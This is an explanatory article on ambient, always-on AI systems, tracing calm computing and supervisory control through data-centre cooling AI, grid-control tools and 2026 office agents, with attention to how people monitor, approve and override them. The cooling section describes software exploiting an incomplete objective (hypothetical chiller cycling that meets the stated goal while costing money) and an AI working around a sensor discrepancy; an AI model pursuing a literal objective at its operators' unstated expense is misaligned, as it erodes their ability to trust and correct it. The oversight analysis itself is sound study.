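# Ambient AI systems: software that runs continuously while people set goals and check results

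## What ambient AI systems are and what they leave to people

An ambient AI system runs in the background and acts on events or timers as well as on a person's request. Users give it a purpose and some limits in advance, and later review what it has done. The label now covers products as different as email assistants and software that listens to a medical consultation and writes the notes.

The mail assistant is the more ordinary of these. Suppose the manager of a small firm receives forty messages between midnight and 7 a.m. Each message starts the assistant, which reads it, checks the calendar and earlier correspondence, and drafts a reply if one seems necessary. At 2:10 a.m. a supplier asks whether a delivery can move to Thursday. By breakfast there is a polite acceptance in the drafts folder, though the manager asked for nothing during the night.

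A chatbot would have done none of this until the manager opened a window and typed. A fixed script can work at any hour without a prompt. For example, a mail filter can move every message with "invoice" in its subject line to the right folder, and anyone who reads its rule knows what it will do with the next message. The assistant also starts without a prompt, but like a chatbot, it uses a language model to compose a new text for each message. Nobody wrote a rule about the supplier and Thursday, so the manager cannot check the assistant by reading its rules beforehand and has to look at what it produces.

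An always-on agent is an ambient AI system that runs on a language model, uses tools such as a calendar or a mail program, and keeps memory between work sessions. Ambient AI can also work without a language model, as in software that learns from sensor readings how to adjust a building's cooling and then adjusts it.

### Where the idea comes from

People wanted to move computers out of sight long before the mail assistant. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described this aim in *Scientific American*, predicting hardware and software so common that nobody would notice them (Weiser, 1991). He argued that people can use tools without thinking, and turn to new goals, only when the tools disappear in this way.

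Computers that surround people all day could constantly interrupt them, so Weiser and Brown (1996), in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, wanted designs that would leave people "serene and in control". They proposed using the periphery of attention, meaning whatever a person is attuned to without attending to it. For example, a driver does not listen to the engine but notices at once when it makes an odd noise. Their best example is the Dangling String, by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. It was eight feet of plastic hung from a small motor that twitched with every bit of data passing through a nearby network cable. On a busy network the string whirled and hummed, and people in the offices around it could follow the traffic without looking up.

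On this account, control depends on people being able to notice trouble without looking for it, as they can when a failing engine sounds different from a healthy one. A draft reply that gives the wrong Thursday looks just like a correct one, so a manager who is paying only peripheral attention won't notice the mistake.

Advisers to the European Commission took up the idea around 2000 under the name "ambient intelligence". They wanted intelligent interfaces inside all kinds of objects, and surroundings that would recognise the people in them and respond, often invisibly. Sleep (2001), in *Ambient Intelligence*, described the concept as essentially an elaboration of Weiser's calm computing. The information society programme that adopted the vision was to receive 3.6 billion euros, the largest allocation in the EU's research budget of the time, according to CORDIS's *Scenarios for the future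 set to stimulate interest in FP6*.

*Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) shows what daily life might then be like through four short stories, compiled with the help of 35 experts. One story describes something close to an always-on agent. Dimitrios, an employee of a food company, wears a "Digital Me" that answers his calls in a copy of his voice while he drinks coffee with his boss. When his wife calls about their son's homework, it tries to put her off, then rates her call as urgent and rings him. Meanwhile, it uses information about Dimitrios's heart medicine to help an older stranger who takes the same one, sending the stranger's device a list of nearby pharmacies and alternative drugs without revealing who Dimitrios is. Dimitrios partly programmed the device at the start and meant to update his instructions from time to time, but never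 did. He trusts it anyway, and nothing goes wrong in the story.

Real systems lagged well behind the scenarios. *AmI Innovation Narrative* quotes a 2010 complaint by José and colleagues that researchers were still building technology from scratch just to make the scenarios possible.

Engineers had meanwhile been studying what remains for the person to do, under the name supervisory control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed an early application, in which an operator directs a partly autonomous underwater vehicle from a distance. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, defined supervisory control as an arrangement in which a person, with a computer's help, interprets what is happening and specifies subgoals, which the computer then tries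 to achieve automatically.

The workshop report *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) distinguishes two senses of supervisory control. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop. It reads sensors, acts on the surroundings, reads the sensors again and corrects itself, as a thermostat does with a heater. The person sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then, and receives reports. The looser sense also covers a computer that only turns a person's command into detailed actions, or condenses data for display, without acting on the feedback. The person at the desk may be unable to tell which kind of system they are using, because in both cases everything passes through the computer.

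The word "supervisory" comes from a comparison with managing office staff. A manager gives general directions, and staff turn them into detailed actions and decide what to include in the summary they send back. Sheridan and Hennessy conclude from this that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in the system.

The present name came from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Chase (2025), in *Introducing ambient agents*, defined them as agents that listen to a stream of events and act on it, possibly on several events at a time. He objected that chatbots require a person to start every piece of work and to hold only one conversation at once, but he did not want full autonomy either. His example was an email assistant he had used for months. It flags documents that only its owner can sign, asks questions it cannot answer itself, such as whether the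 owner wants to attend a conference, and submits drafted replies for approval before sending them.

An escalation is a system's own request for a person's decision or help. Chase's design relies heavily on escalations, which work when the system can detect that something is wrong. An assistant that misreads "Thursday the 12th" and finds the date free in the calendar detects no problem to report.

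### The five human jobs

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. The supervisor moves quickly between monitoring and making small adjustments, takes longer to return from intervening to giving new instructions, and applies what they have learned to planning only at long intervals.

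For ambient AI systems a slightly different division is more useful, with five jobs: setting goals, setting limits, monitoring, intervention and validation.

Setting goals means telling the system what result a person wants. Setting limits means deciding what the system may read, change or spend, and what it must not do without asking. The 1984 cycle includes both under planning and instructing, which suited a machine whose designers had listed its possible actions. They need to be separate for a language model with access to a mail account. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on AI agents, give the example of the instruction "Handle my travel". It states a goal but doesn't specify the spending limit, which airports are acceptable, whether a non-refundable ticket is allowed or who may see the traveller's passport. They want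 software to enforce such limits as explicit permissions, because being technically able to do something is poor evidence that an agent was authorised to do it.

Limits also go out of date. A scheduled agent keeps its permissions after the conversation in which someone granted them, and Zhu and Cai point out that it may then encounter changed policies or people nobody had considered. They recommend budgets, conditions for renewal and a way to revoke access, none of which Dimitrios had.

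Monitoring is watching a running system closely enough to notice a fault. Intervention is stopping, correcting or taking over the system while it runs, and it is harder than pressing a stop button. The book chapter *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* describes the operator as working through a talented assistant and having to estimate the state of the system before deciding whether it needs human skill at all. An operator who has not been watching has no earlier observations on which to base that estimate.

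Validation is a person's check that finished work is correct and is what that person wanted. The 1984 cycle has no separate step for it, probably because its typical system was a power plant or an aircraft, where an operator can see from the instruments whether the process is succeeding as it runs. An office assistant delivers separate pieces of work that somebody has to read. Learning, the last step of the 1984 cycle, here means returning to the first two jobs. For example, a manager who finds a bad draft changes the instructions or narrows the permissions.

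### In the loop and on the loop

Zhu and Cai list seven positions a person may occupy in an automated system, each with different information and a different workload. They argue that a "human in the loop", the usual reassurance about these systems, can therefore mean several things and is not a safeguard that is simply present or absent. The table below applies their list to the mail assistant.

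| What the manager does | In view | Out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | The instruction "answer routine mail" | The messages that will arrive |
| Approves a plan | "Accept the supplier's new date" | The date and address the assistant will fill in |
| Confirms one action | One draft and its recipient | Messages the assistant decided to ignore |
| Monitors the stream | Every step, in a log of several hundred lines | Which of the lines matters |
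| Intervenes during the work | A half-finished task | The reasons for the earlier steps, unless the log has them |
| Inspects the result | The finished reply | The original message, unless the manager opens it |
| Investigates an incident | The complaint and the log | Anything the log did not record |

Zhu and Cai argue that adding a person at one point does not make up for the lack of one at another. A user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level detail, and an operator who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds. They argue from the design of these systems and did not measure how often people miss things. They say a measurement should cover, among other things, whether people detect faults, how well they intervene and whether the system recovers, none of which can be inferred from the presence of an approval button.

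Two arrangements recur often. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can stop it. Both terms are common in the debate about weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of human-on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under an operator who can override them. Usage varies. Chase uses "human in the loop" for all three ways his assistant contacts its owner, including a notification, after which the assistant does nothing. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI, objects that speakers often don't say which loop they mean, since "loop" can refer to a strategic decision or to second-to-second control.

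One system can use both arrangements. The mail assistant might file newsletters by itself, with the manager on the loop, and hold every outgoing reply for approval, with the manager in the loop. Pressing "send" on a draft both confirms that the text is right and permits the assistant to send it, so a manager in a hurry may give permission without checking the text.

Moving people from in the loop to on the loop is appealing because work can continue while they sleep. LangChain's *UX for Agents, Part 2* recommends this change for background agents, which requires letting users see every step, pause the work and return to an earlier step. If the agent made a wrong choice at step 4 of 10, the user can go back and type in the correct action, tell the agent how to do better, or change its instructions and rerun from that point. This depends on software that saves the agent's state after each step.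 Going back restores only that state, so it does not undo outside actions such as a reply sent to a supplier at step 5.

Whether a person on the loop has any control depends on when they learn what the system has done. The detection delay is the time between a system's wrong action and the moment a responsible person learns of it. If the assistant sends the mistaken acceptance at ten past two and the manager looks at half past seven, the delay is five hours and twenty minutes. Zhu and Cai apply the same test to approval. An agent that asks for approval after taking an irreversible action has only notified the person, who had no control over it. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* adds that many automated systems work too fast for anyone to challenge them, and that people who supervise a largely autonomous machine get bored and stop watching.

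Checking results is more boring when the system is reliable, even if mistakes still happen often enough to matter. Zhu and Cai show that if a system succeeds with probability *p* on one run, and errors are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. If the mail assistant handles 99 in 100 messages correctly, the chance that it handles forty in a night without a mistake is 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 0.67, so roughly one night in three contains a mistake. Yet the manager who reads everything sees ninety-nine good results for each bad one, and so has every reason to start skimming.

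Sheridan and Hennessy stress that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, whatever its real record. An operator with too little trust wastes time on checks and ends up doing the job by hand. Operators can also trust a system too much. In a 1982 study by Wood, which Sheridan and Hennessy cite, some fairly inexperienced operators chose to hand a task to a computer algorithm even though the evidence in front of them showed that they were faster and better at it themselves.

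The case for leaving goals, limits and checks to people holds only if they can still do these jobs when the system is fast, nearly always right and mostly out of sight. There are long-standing reasons to doubt that they can. In 1983, for example, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people the hardest parts of a task and takes away their practice. Whether she was right is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from one job to another. The evidence comes from data centres, offices, clinics, a ship's bridge and a power grid, and some of the best-documented cases involve automation without AI.

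## Data-centre cooling: people set the limits, software runs the plant

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry away. Chillers are refrigeration machines that cool water, and cooling towers release heat outdoors by evaporation. Operators control the plant by choosing setpoints, which are target values such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. Simple automatic controllers run each machine to meet its target. Choosing good setpoints is hard because the machines affect one another. For example, colder water from the towers takes more power to produce but lets the chillers work less.

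Google and its AI lab DeepMind handed the choice of cooling settings to software in two steps. Their 2016 system recommended settings, and operators carried them out. The 2018 system changed the settings itself, so operators went from carrying out its recommendations (being "in the loop") to supervising it (being "on the loop").

### From advice to control

Evans and Gao (2016) described the first system in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. They trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the building's total energy use to that of its computers. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overheads use 20 per cent as much energy as the computers. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour,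 so that the system would not recommend settings that took the plant outside its operating limits.

Evans and Gao reported that a test at one live data centre cut cooling energy by 40 per cent and the PUE overhead by 15 per cent, which would lower a PUE of 1.2 to 1.17. They published a graph of one typical day, on which the PUE fell when engineers switched the recommendations on and rose when they switched them off. The graph suggests that the recommendations lowered the PUE, but one day at one site is weak evidence of savings over a year. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticised Evans and Gao's claim in 2018 for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

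The operators learned some new practices from the advice, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. However, Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that following the advice took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. That labour was the reason for the change, and Gamble and Gao do not claim that the operators had been rejecting good settings or letting bad ones through.

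The 2018 system repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud collects a snapshot of the plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperatures.
3. The software discards combinations that would break a safety limit, along with any whose effects it cannot predict confidently.
4. From what remains, it picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre.
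5. The local control system checks the settings against its own limits and then applies them.

Gamble and Gao reported a 12 per cent improvement in the energy needed for each unit of cooling at launch, rising to around 30 per cent over nine months, compared with the sites' performance before AI control. This comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes over the same period. They also limited the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety.

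### What the safety features do for the operators

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The table matches each with the human job it mainly supports.

| Safety feature | Human job | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Setting limits | Exclude settings with poorly understood effects |
| Two-layer verification | Setting limits | Applies the operators' limits in the cloud, then local limits at the plant |
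| Continuous monitoring | Monitoring | Checks all the time for broken safety limits |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | Monitoring | Keeps readings and commands up to date |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | Intervention | Removes the AI from control if it breaks a limit, without waiting for a person |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | Intervention | Give operators a working controller to return to |
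| Smooth transfer | Intervention | Prevents sudden changes in the plant during a handover |
| Human override | Intervention | Lets an operator's command replace any AI action |

Half of the items on the list are about intervention. An operator who distrusts the AI can turn off AI control at any time. The plant then goes back to the on-site rules, so nobody has to run it by hand.

Nothing on the list helps people validate the results, but here they can do much of that with the energy meter. It shows within days whether the plant uses less power for the same cooling, though not whether the operators forgot to set a limit.

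### A test against ordinary control

Better evidence on savings comes from outside Google. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, to adapt the method for two other sites. One was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other was a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its actions which ones bring it closer to a goal.

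The AI and Trane's ordinary rule-based controller ran the plant at each site on alternate days for three months, so that both operated under similar weather and demand. The researchers discarded the first two hours of data after each handover because the previous controller's actions could still affect them. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and it kept within the limits about as often as the ordinary controller.

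Trane had tuned its rules before the test, so the AI's savings may be larger when compared with an average plant. But the tests ran as the seasons changed, and the AI did best in cool weather with low demand. In hot weather the machines run close to full capacity, which leaves the AI fewer choices, so a summer test would probably have shown smaller savings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

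The engineers also had to validate the software before letting it control the plant. An early version predicted energy use well while ignoring the settings. The old rules had nearly always chosen the same settings, so the historical data contained little about the effects of changing them. An AI needs that information to choose settings by their predicted effects. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote a few dozen tests from engineering knowledge and past data. For example, running two chillers takes more energy than running one at low load, but less at high load. A model failed if its predictions did not follow such patterns, however accurate it was on average.

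### A goal as an objective plus constraints

"Cool the building cheaply" is too vague for software to act on. Engineers turn it into an objective, a quantity to make as small or as large as possible, plus constraints that any acceptable solution must meet. In simplified form, the problem Luo and colleagues gave their software was to choose settings *a* that

minimise *E*(*a*), subject to *x* ≤ *a* ≤ *y* and *c*(*a*) ≤ *u*.

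Here *E* is the plant's predicted energy use. The first constraint keeps each setting between a lower bound *x* and an upper bound *y*, and software can guarantee it by never sending a value outside the range. The second constraint limits results, such as a water temperature *c* that must stay below *u*. No one can guarantee a result in advance, because it depends on the weather and how the building responds.

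The software chose from up to 100,000 candidate combinations of 12 settings. For each candidate, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the results that had limits. When the predictions differed, the software added their standard deviation to their average as a safety margin. Suppose the water must stay below 45°F (about 7°C), and the predictions for one candidate average 44.6°F with a standard deviation of 0.6°F. The sum is 45.2°F, so the software discards the candidate even though the average is within the limit.

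All of this protects only the limits that someone has written down. In a hypothetical plant with two chillers, electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour and each chiller start causes $5 of wear. The operators tell the software to minimise energy use and keep the water cold, but they don't mention wear.

| Use of the second chiller | Average power | Starts per day | Energy saved per day | Wear per day | Net gain |
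|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs all day | 300 kW | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Stops overnight | 290 kW | 1 | $24 | $5 | $19 |
| Stops at every dip in demand | 280 kW | 40 | $48 | $200 | −$152 |

The software picks the last option, which uses the least energy and keeps the water cold. It has done what the operators asked, but they lose $152 a day while the meter shows a record low. They may not find out until a compressor fails, which could take months.

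The operators could repair the instruction either by adding the cost of wear to the objective or by limiting how often a chiller may start. Luo and colleagues had a limit of the second kind, which let a chiller turn on and off at most once every two hours. The software therefore had to predict whether the remaining chillers could cope for two hours, but its model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. So the team used hand-written rules instead of the learned model to set the number of chillers.

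Adding penalties to the objective was even harder. Small violations of some limits were acceptable, but the researchers found it very hard to get people to quantify how bad these violations were.

### Writing down what operators know

The final list for the AI had 59 constraints on settings and 24 on results. Luo and colleagues explain that a facility manager could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but could hardly list every such situation beforehand in mathematical form. Managers had never needed to write such a list. One temperature limit turned out to be a nested formula of minimums and maximums over several readings and values that a manager could change.

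The first list of constraints contained mistakes. Some constraints contradicted each other, which left no permitted setting, so the ordinary controller took over again. Others were too strict. The researchers regularly compared the AI's choices with the ordinary controller's, and several times they found the ordinary controller making sensible moves that the list didn't allow the AI to make. They worked with Trane to loosen those limits.

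Both checks catch limits that are too tight, because software with too little freedom stalls or does worse than its rival. Neither reveals a missing limit, which may even make the software look better, as in the chiller example. This is a reason for experienced operators to keep reviewing the AI's choices after the energy figures look good.

Disagreement between sensors caused another problem. In some cases a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main one on the supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The AI learned to set that chiller to 47°F so that the main thermometer read exactly 45°F. An operator who saw only the chiller's setting might have thought the AI was breaking the limit. The correction saved energy, but it was safe only if the main thermometer was accurate.

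Ordinary control remained the default throughout. The AI could not act until a building operator flipped a switch. It lost control automatically if it broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or produced no settings. The researchers and Trane could also disable it whenever its choices made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

### Cooling plants and power grids in 2025 and 2026

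Several companies now run or test such systems, but independent measurements are still scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a production data centre.

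The newest data centres leave people less time to react. When a large AI job starts, thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI control for cooling, says ordinary controllers respond three to five minutes late because they wait for the coolant to warm up. Its agent monitors the chips' power use instead and changes the setpoint in under ten seconds. In live clusters, including some at the cloud company CoreWeave, Phaidra reports temperature overshoots 75 to 80 per cent smaller than with well-tuned ordinary controllers. It is extending the system across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet. The figures come from the company's own press release. If they are accurate, people could not approve each change at that speed and would have to set limits beforehand.

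Others are moving more slowly. NTT Data and Daikin planned to start a proof of concept in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. *LC-Opt* (2025), which simulates a liquid-cooling plant for testing AI controllers, proposes a "shadow mode" before any live control. The AI would receive real sensor data and compute its decisions, but the plant would only log them, so operators could compare them with the existing controller's actions.

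Most AI in power grids still only advises. The EU project AI4REALNET studies AI for electricity, railways and air traffic at three levels of automation: full human control, people and AI learning together, and full AI control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that by September 2025 the project had defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures and was testing its methods in simulated networks. The project's grid software, AINETUS, recommends actions to control-room staff and explains how confident it is in them. LF Energy's *AINETUS* lists the software at the "sandbox" stage.

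A tool called GridOptions is used in a real control room at the Dutch grid operator TenneT. It predicts overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and offers several plans for relieving them, with evidence for and against each. Operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), a study partly funded through AI4REALNET, tested the tool with all eight of its users. Every operator completed the tasks, some with help, and their trust in AI averaged 69 out of 100. The study included no cases of poor advice from the tool, so it did not test whether operators would notice them.

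Swissgrid, Switzerland's grid operator, has given software direct control of one task. Electricity supply and demand must always match, and when they don't, Swissgrid buys "control energy" from power producers and others to correct the difference. According to Swissgrid (2026), an AI tool first advised operators on what to buy. They doubted it and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time, and the company even brought interns into the control room to increase its use. As at Google, advice that took too much work to follow led to automation. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned the tool into an "autopilot" that activates control energy by itself, while operators regularly check the results.

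The benefits are hard to isolate. In its annual report, Swissgrid credits the autopilot with saving tens of millions of francs. In a January media release, Swissgrid (2026) reported that activations of one kind of control energy fell by 22 per cent between the first ten months of 2024 and the same period of 2025. It attributed only part of the fall to the AI, since forecasts of solar power had also improved.

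### Why cooling is a favourable case

Instruments can measure whether a cooling system meets its goal, which they can't do for a night's worth of email replies. The AI also has few possible actions. Luo and colleagues' software could change 12 settings within fixed ranges, so engineers could at least try to list every limit. Software can check those limits every five minutes, so it can quickly detect any violation that someone thought to define.

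The same conditions may explain why Swissgrid could automate balancing while TenneT's tool only advises. Balancing has a measurable cost and a limited set of offers to choose from. Relieving overloaded lines involves a vast number of possible switching actions and several competing aims, as Viebahn and colleagues point out, and a mistake can spread into a blackout. One operator's use of AI can also affect others. In simulations described in RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, the grid began to perform worse as more operators adopted AI, because operators without it struggled to respond to its unexpected moves.

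Cooling plants also have a fallback that people know works. During Luo and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary controller ran each plant every other day, so if the AI had failed, the building would have gone back to the previous day's routine. When background automation failed in a cloud service, engineers had no such routine and had to repair its state by hand. A cooling plant could lose this advantage if it moved permanently to AI control, because the old rules might go unused for months while equipment and demand changed. Operators would then need to run the plant on the old rules occasionally to check whether they still worked.

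## Personal and office assistants that keep working between messages

An office assistant can do many more kinds of tasks than a cooling controller because it may have access to someone's mail, calendar, files and shop accounts. By late 2026, four large AI companies had announced always-on agents for personal and office work.

Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, Google's Gemini Spark and Anthropic's Claude Duet are agents that run in the cloud, so they keep working when the user's own devices are off. Muse drew an estimated 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* reports that they reached Plus subscribers worldwide in December. Gemini Spark works across Gmail, Docs and Sheets. Claude Duet opened in October to invited subscribers in the United States.

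### How an always-on agent works

Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building always-on agents* (2026), says that an always-on agent spends most of its time asleep; "always-on" describes what the user experiences. When an event wakes it, the agent does the task, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a run. A run takes place in a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls.

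Agents cost less to run if they sleep when they have nothing to do. Cloudflare, which rents out computing, gives the example in its guide *Long-running agents* of 10,000 agents that each work 1 per cent of the time, so only about 100 need a computer at any moment.

An agent can't detect new messages while it is inactive. Claude Duet checks its user's accounts every few hours because constant monitoring would quickly use up the subscriber's allowance, according to Sada El-Balad's *أنثروبيك تطلق سلاحها الجديد*. If it checked every three hours, a message would wait an hour and a half on average. Anthropic warns users that an urgent message may arrive between checks.

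Anthropic's guide lists five parts that surround the language model: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. For example, a supplier's 2:10 a.m. email asking to move a delivery to Thursday can pass through all five.

The mail service sends the message to an event inbox instead of calling the agent directly. One program writes the message into a durable list, usually a database table, and another program, the worker, picks it up. Anthropic gives two reasons for using an inbox. If every source of events called the agent directly, two events at the same moment could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. Suppose the supplier writes again at 2:11, "Sorry, I meant Friday." Two competing runs might accept both days. If a worker takes the messages in order, the second run can check what the first one did. The inbox can also discard duplicates, so that a message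 delivered twice doesn't get two replies.

Some work has to start without an incoming message. If the supplier promises to confirm by Wednesday noon, the agent can set a timer to wake it then and check for the confirmation. Cloudflare stores these timers in the agent's database, because a timer kept only in memory is lost when the agent goes to sleep or the machine restarts. A timer can also wake an agent at regular intervals to check whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, does this every 30 minutes by default.

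The software has to store the assistant's memory outside the language model, because the model's only information about the firm is the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When a run begins, the software fills the window with the new email and any saved notes that seem relevant, such as one saying that the warehouse closes at four on Thursdays.

Permissions determine which of the model's proposed actions go ahead. For example, the assistant might be able to read the calendar without approval but need approval to send a reply. Its work reaches people through the outbox, which here holds the draft and notifies the manager that a reply is waiting.

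The agent can sleep while it waits for an answer. Cloudflare expects the wait to last hours or days when a person has to approve something, and the facts may change in that time. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, is mainly about keeping waiting agents from losing their work, but it treats changed facts as a separate problem from surviving a crash. If another firm books the Thursday slot at six, the reply that the manager approves at half past seven will be out of date, though it was correct when the agent wrote it. A careful design would check the calendar again between approval and sending.

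### Notify, question and review

Chase names three ways his email assistant contacts its owner: "notify" for a flagged document, "question" for a missing fact and "review" for a draft that needs approval. Review is for kinds of action dangerous enough to need a person's agreement, and the owner can approve the action, edit it or tell the agent how to change it.

An agent asks a question only when it detects a problem, but a developer can program the software to hold every outgoing email for review, however confident the model is. The software would then hold a draft with the wrong Thursday even if the agent hadn't noticed the mistake.

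Chase expects reviews to train the agent as well. Corrections go into its long-term memory, so a manager who changes "Dear Sir" to "Hi Tom" teaches it a preference that nobody would think to put in the instructions. The agent stops learning this way if the manager gets used to approving drafts that are merely good enough. If it also learns from approvals, it might even treat those drafts as examples of what the manager wants.

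LangChain first sent these messages through Slack, an office chat program, because everyone there already had it open. Unanswered messages soon piled up into a backlog that was hard to search, so the company built an "agent inbox", modelled on email inboxes and customer support ticketing systems, which shows every open request until somebody deals with it. At its launch in January 2025, the inbox sorted requests only by time, so a question about a conference could appear above an urgent reply to a customer. LangChain planned to add sorting by priority later.

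### When asking is worth the interruption

Every question an agent asks takes some of its owner's time, so an agent that asked about everything would save none. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a rule for when to ask. His example was LookOut, a program that read email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. It estimated how likely the user was to want this, then chose to act, ask or do nothing, whichever had the highest expected value (the average value of the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is).

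The rule is easy to apply to the mail assistant with some invented numbers. A reply that the manager wants, and that is right, saves 2 minutes. A wrong one costs 60 minutes of phone calls and apologies. Asking costs half a minute whatever the answer, and for now the manager catches every wrong draft. If *p* is the probability that the reply is wanted and right, the expected gains in minutes are:

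- staying silent: 0
- asking: 2*p* − 0.5
- acting: 2*p* − 60(1 − *p*)

Asking is better than staying silent when 2*p* is more than 0.5, so when *p* is above 0.25. Acting is better than asking when the expected damage, 60(1 − *p*), is less than the half minute the question takes, so when *p* is above about 0.992.

| Probability *p* | Silence | Asking | Acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.3 | −53.8 | Silence |
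| 0.90 | 0 | 1.3 | −4.2 | Asking |
| 0.995 | 0 | 1.49 | 1.69 | Acting |

If the manager is in a meeting and each question takes up 1.5 minutes of their time, the agent should ask only when the probability that they want the reply is between 0.75 and 0.975. It should stay silent below that range and send the reply without asking above it. The range is now narrower at both ends, so the agent stays silent in more cases and also acts without asking in more cases. At 0.6, it says nothing about a reply the manager would probably have liked. At 0.98, it sends the reply, although one such reply in fifty is wrong. If a question takes up more than about 1.94 minutes, the agent should never ask, and should act above 0.968 and otherwise stay silent.

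This is a reason to reduce the effort each question takes to answer. Going through an inbox of questions in one sitting probably takes the manager less effort per question than answering them one at a time during the day, though the answers come later. According to Sada El-Balad, Anthropic is using the Duet preview to collect users' opinions on how often the agent should message them.

The time needed to fix a mistake matters just as much. Suppose each question takes half a minute. If a newsletter filed in the wrong folder takes one minute to fix, the agent should file it without asking whenever *p* is above 0.5. For a payment that would take 100 hours to recover, the threshold is about 0.9999. No agent is likely to have a long enough record to establish such a figure. Even 99 per cent and 99.5 per cent are hard to tell apart, since over 400 replies they differ by only about two mistakes,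 four against two.

The calculation also assumes that the manager catches the wrong drafts. If the manager misses one in ten, asking is better than staying silent only above a probability of about 0.81, instead of 0.25, because most of the drafts the agent was unsure about should not have been written. Experiments are needed to measure how carefully people read such requests.

### What the 2026 products ask about

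As a rough version of Horvitz's rule, the companies mostly sort actions by kind instead of calculating a probability for each one. A payment or an email to a customer can do a lot of damage, so the agent asks for approval however confident it is. The table compares the four products by the rules their makers have described.

| Agent | When it needs the user | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Dots | When built-in rules or the user's own rules require approval; always for critical actions such as changing an account password | Background research is read-only; users can block kinds of action entirely |
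| Google's Gemini Spark | Before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending email | Works mainly within Google's own services |
| Meta's Muse | When a task needs a decision or approval | Users choose the apps and permissions; a system called Sentinel monitors the agent |
| Anthropic's Claude Duet | Before actions such as sending a message, paying, signing or deleting | No securities trading or transfers between accounts, even with approval |

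OpenAI's Dots leave the most decisions to their users. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026), users can set rules that let an agent perform an action alone, require it to ask first, or forbid the action. Users can't change some requirements. For example, password changes always need a person, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила dots* (2026).

OpenAI also limits what a Dot can do when it has no assigned task. During this time the Dot does "proactive research", reading the connected apps for things that may need attention, but it cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a Dot that noticed a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved. The Dot didn't need permission to read or draft, so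 the tester only had to approve the finished invoice.

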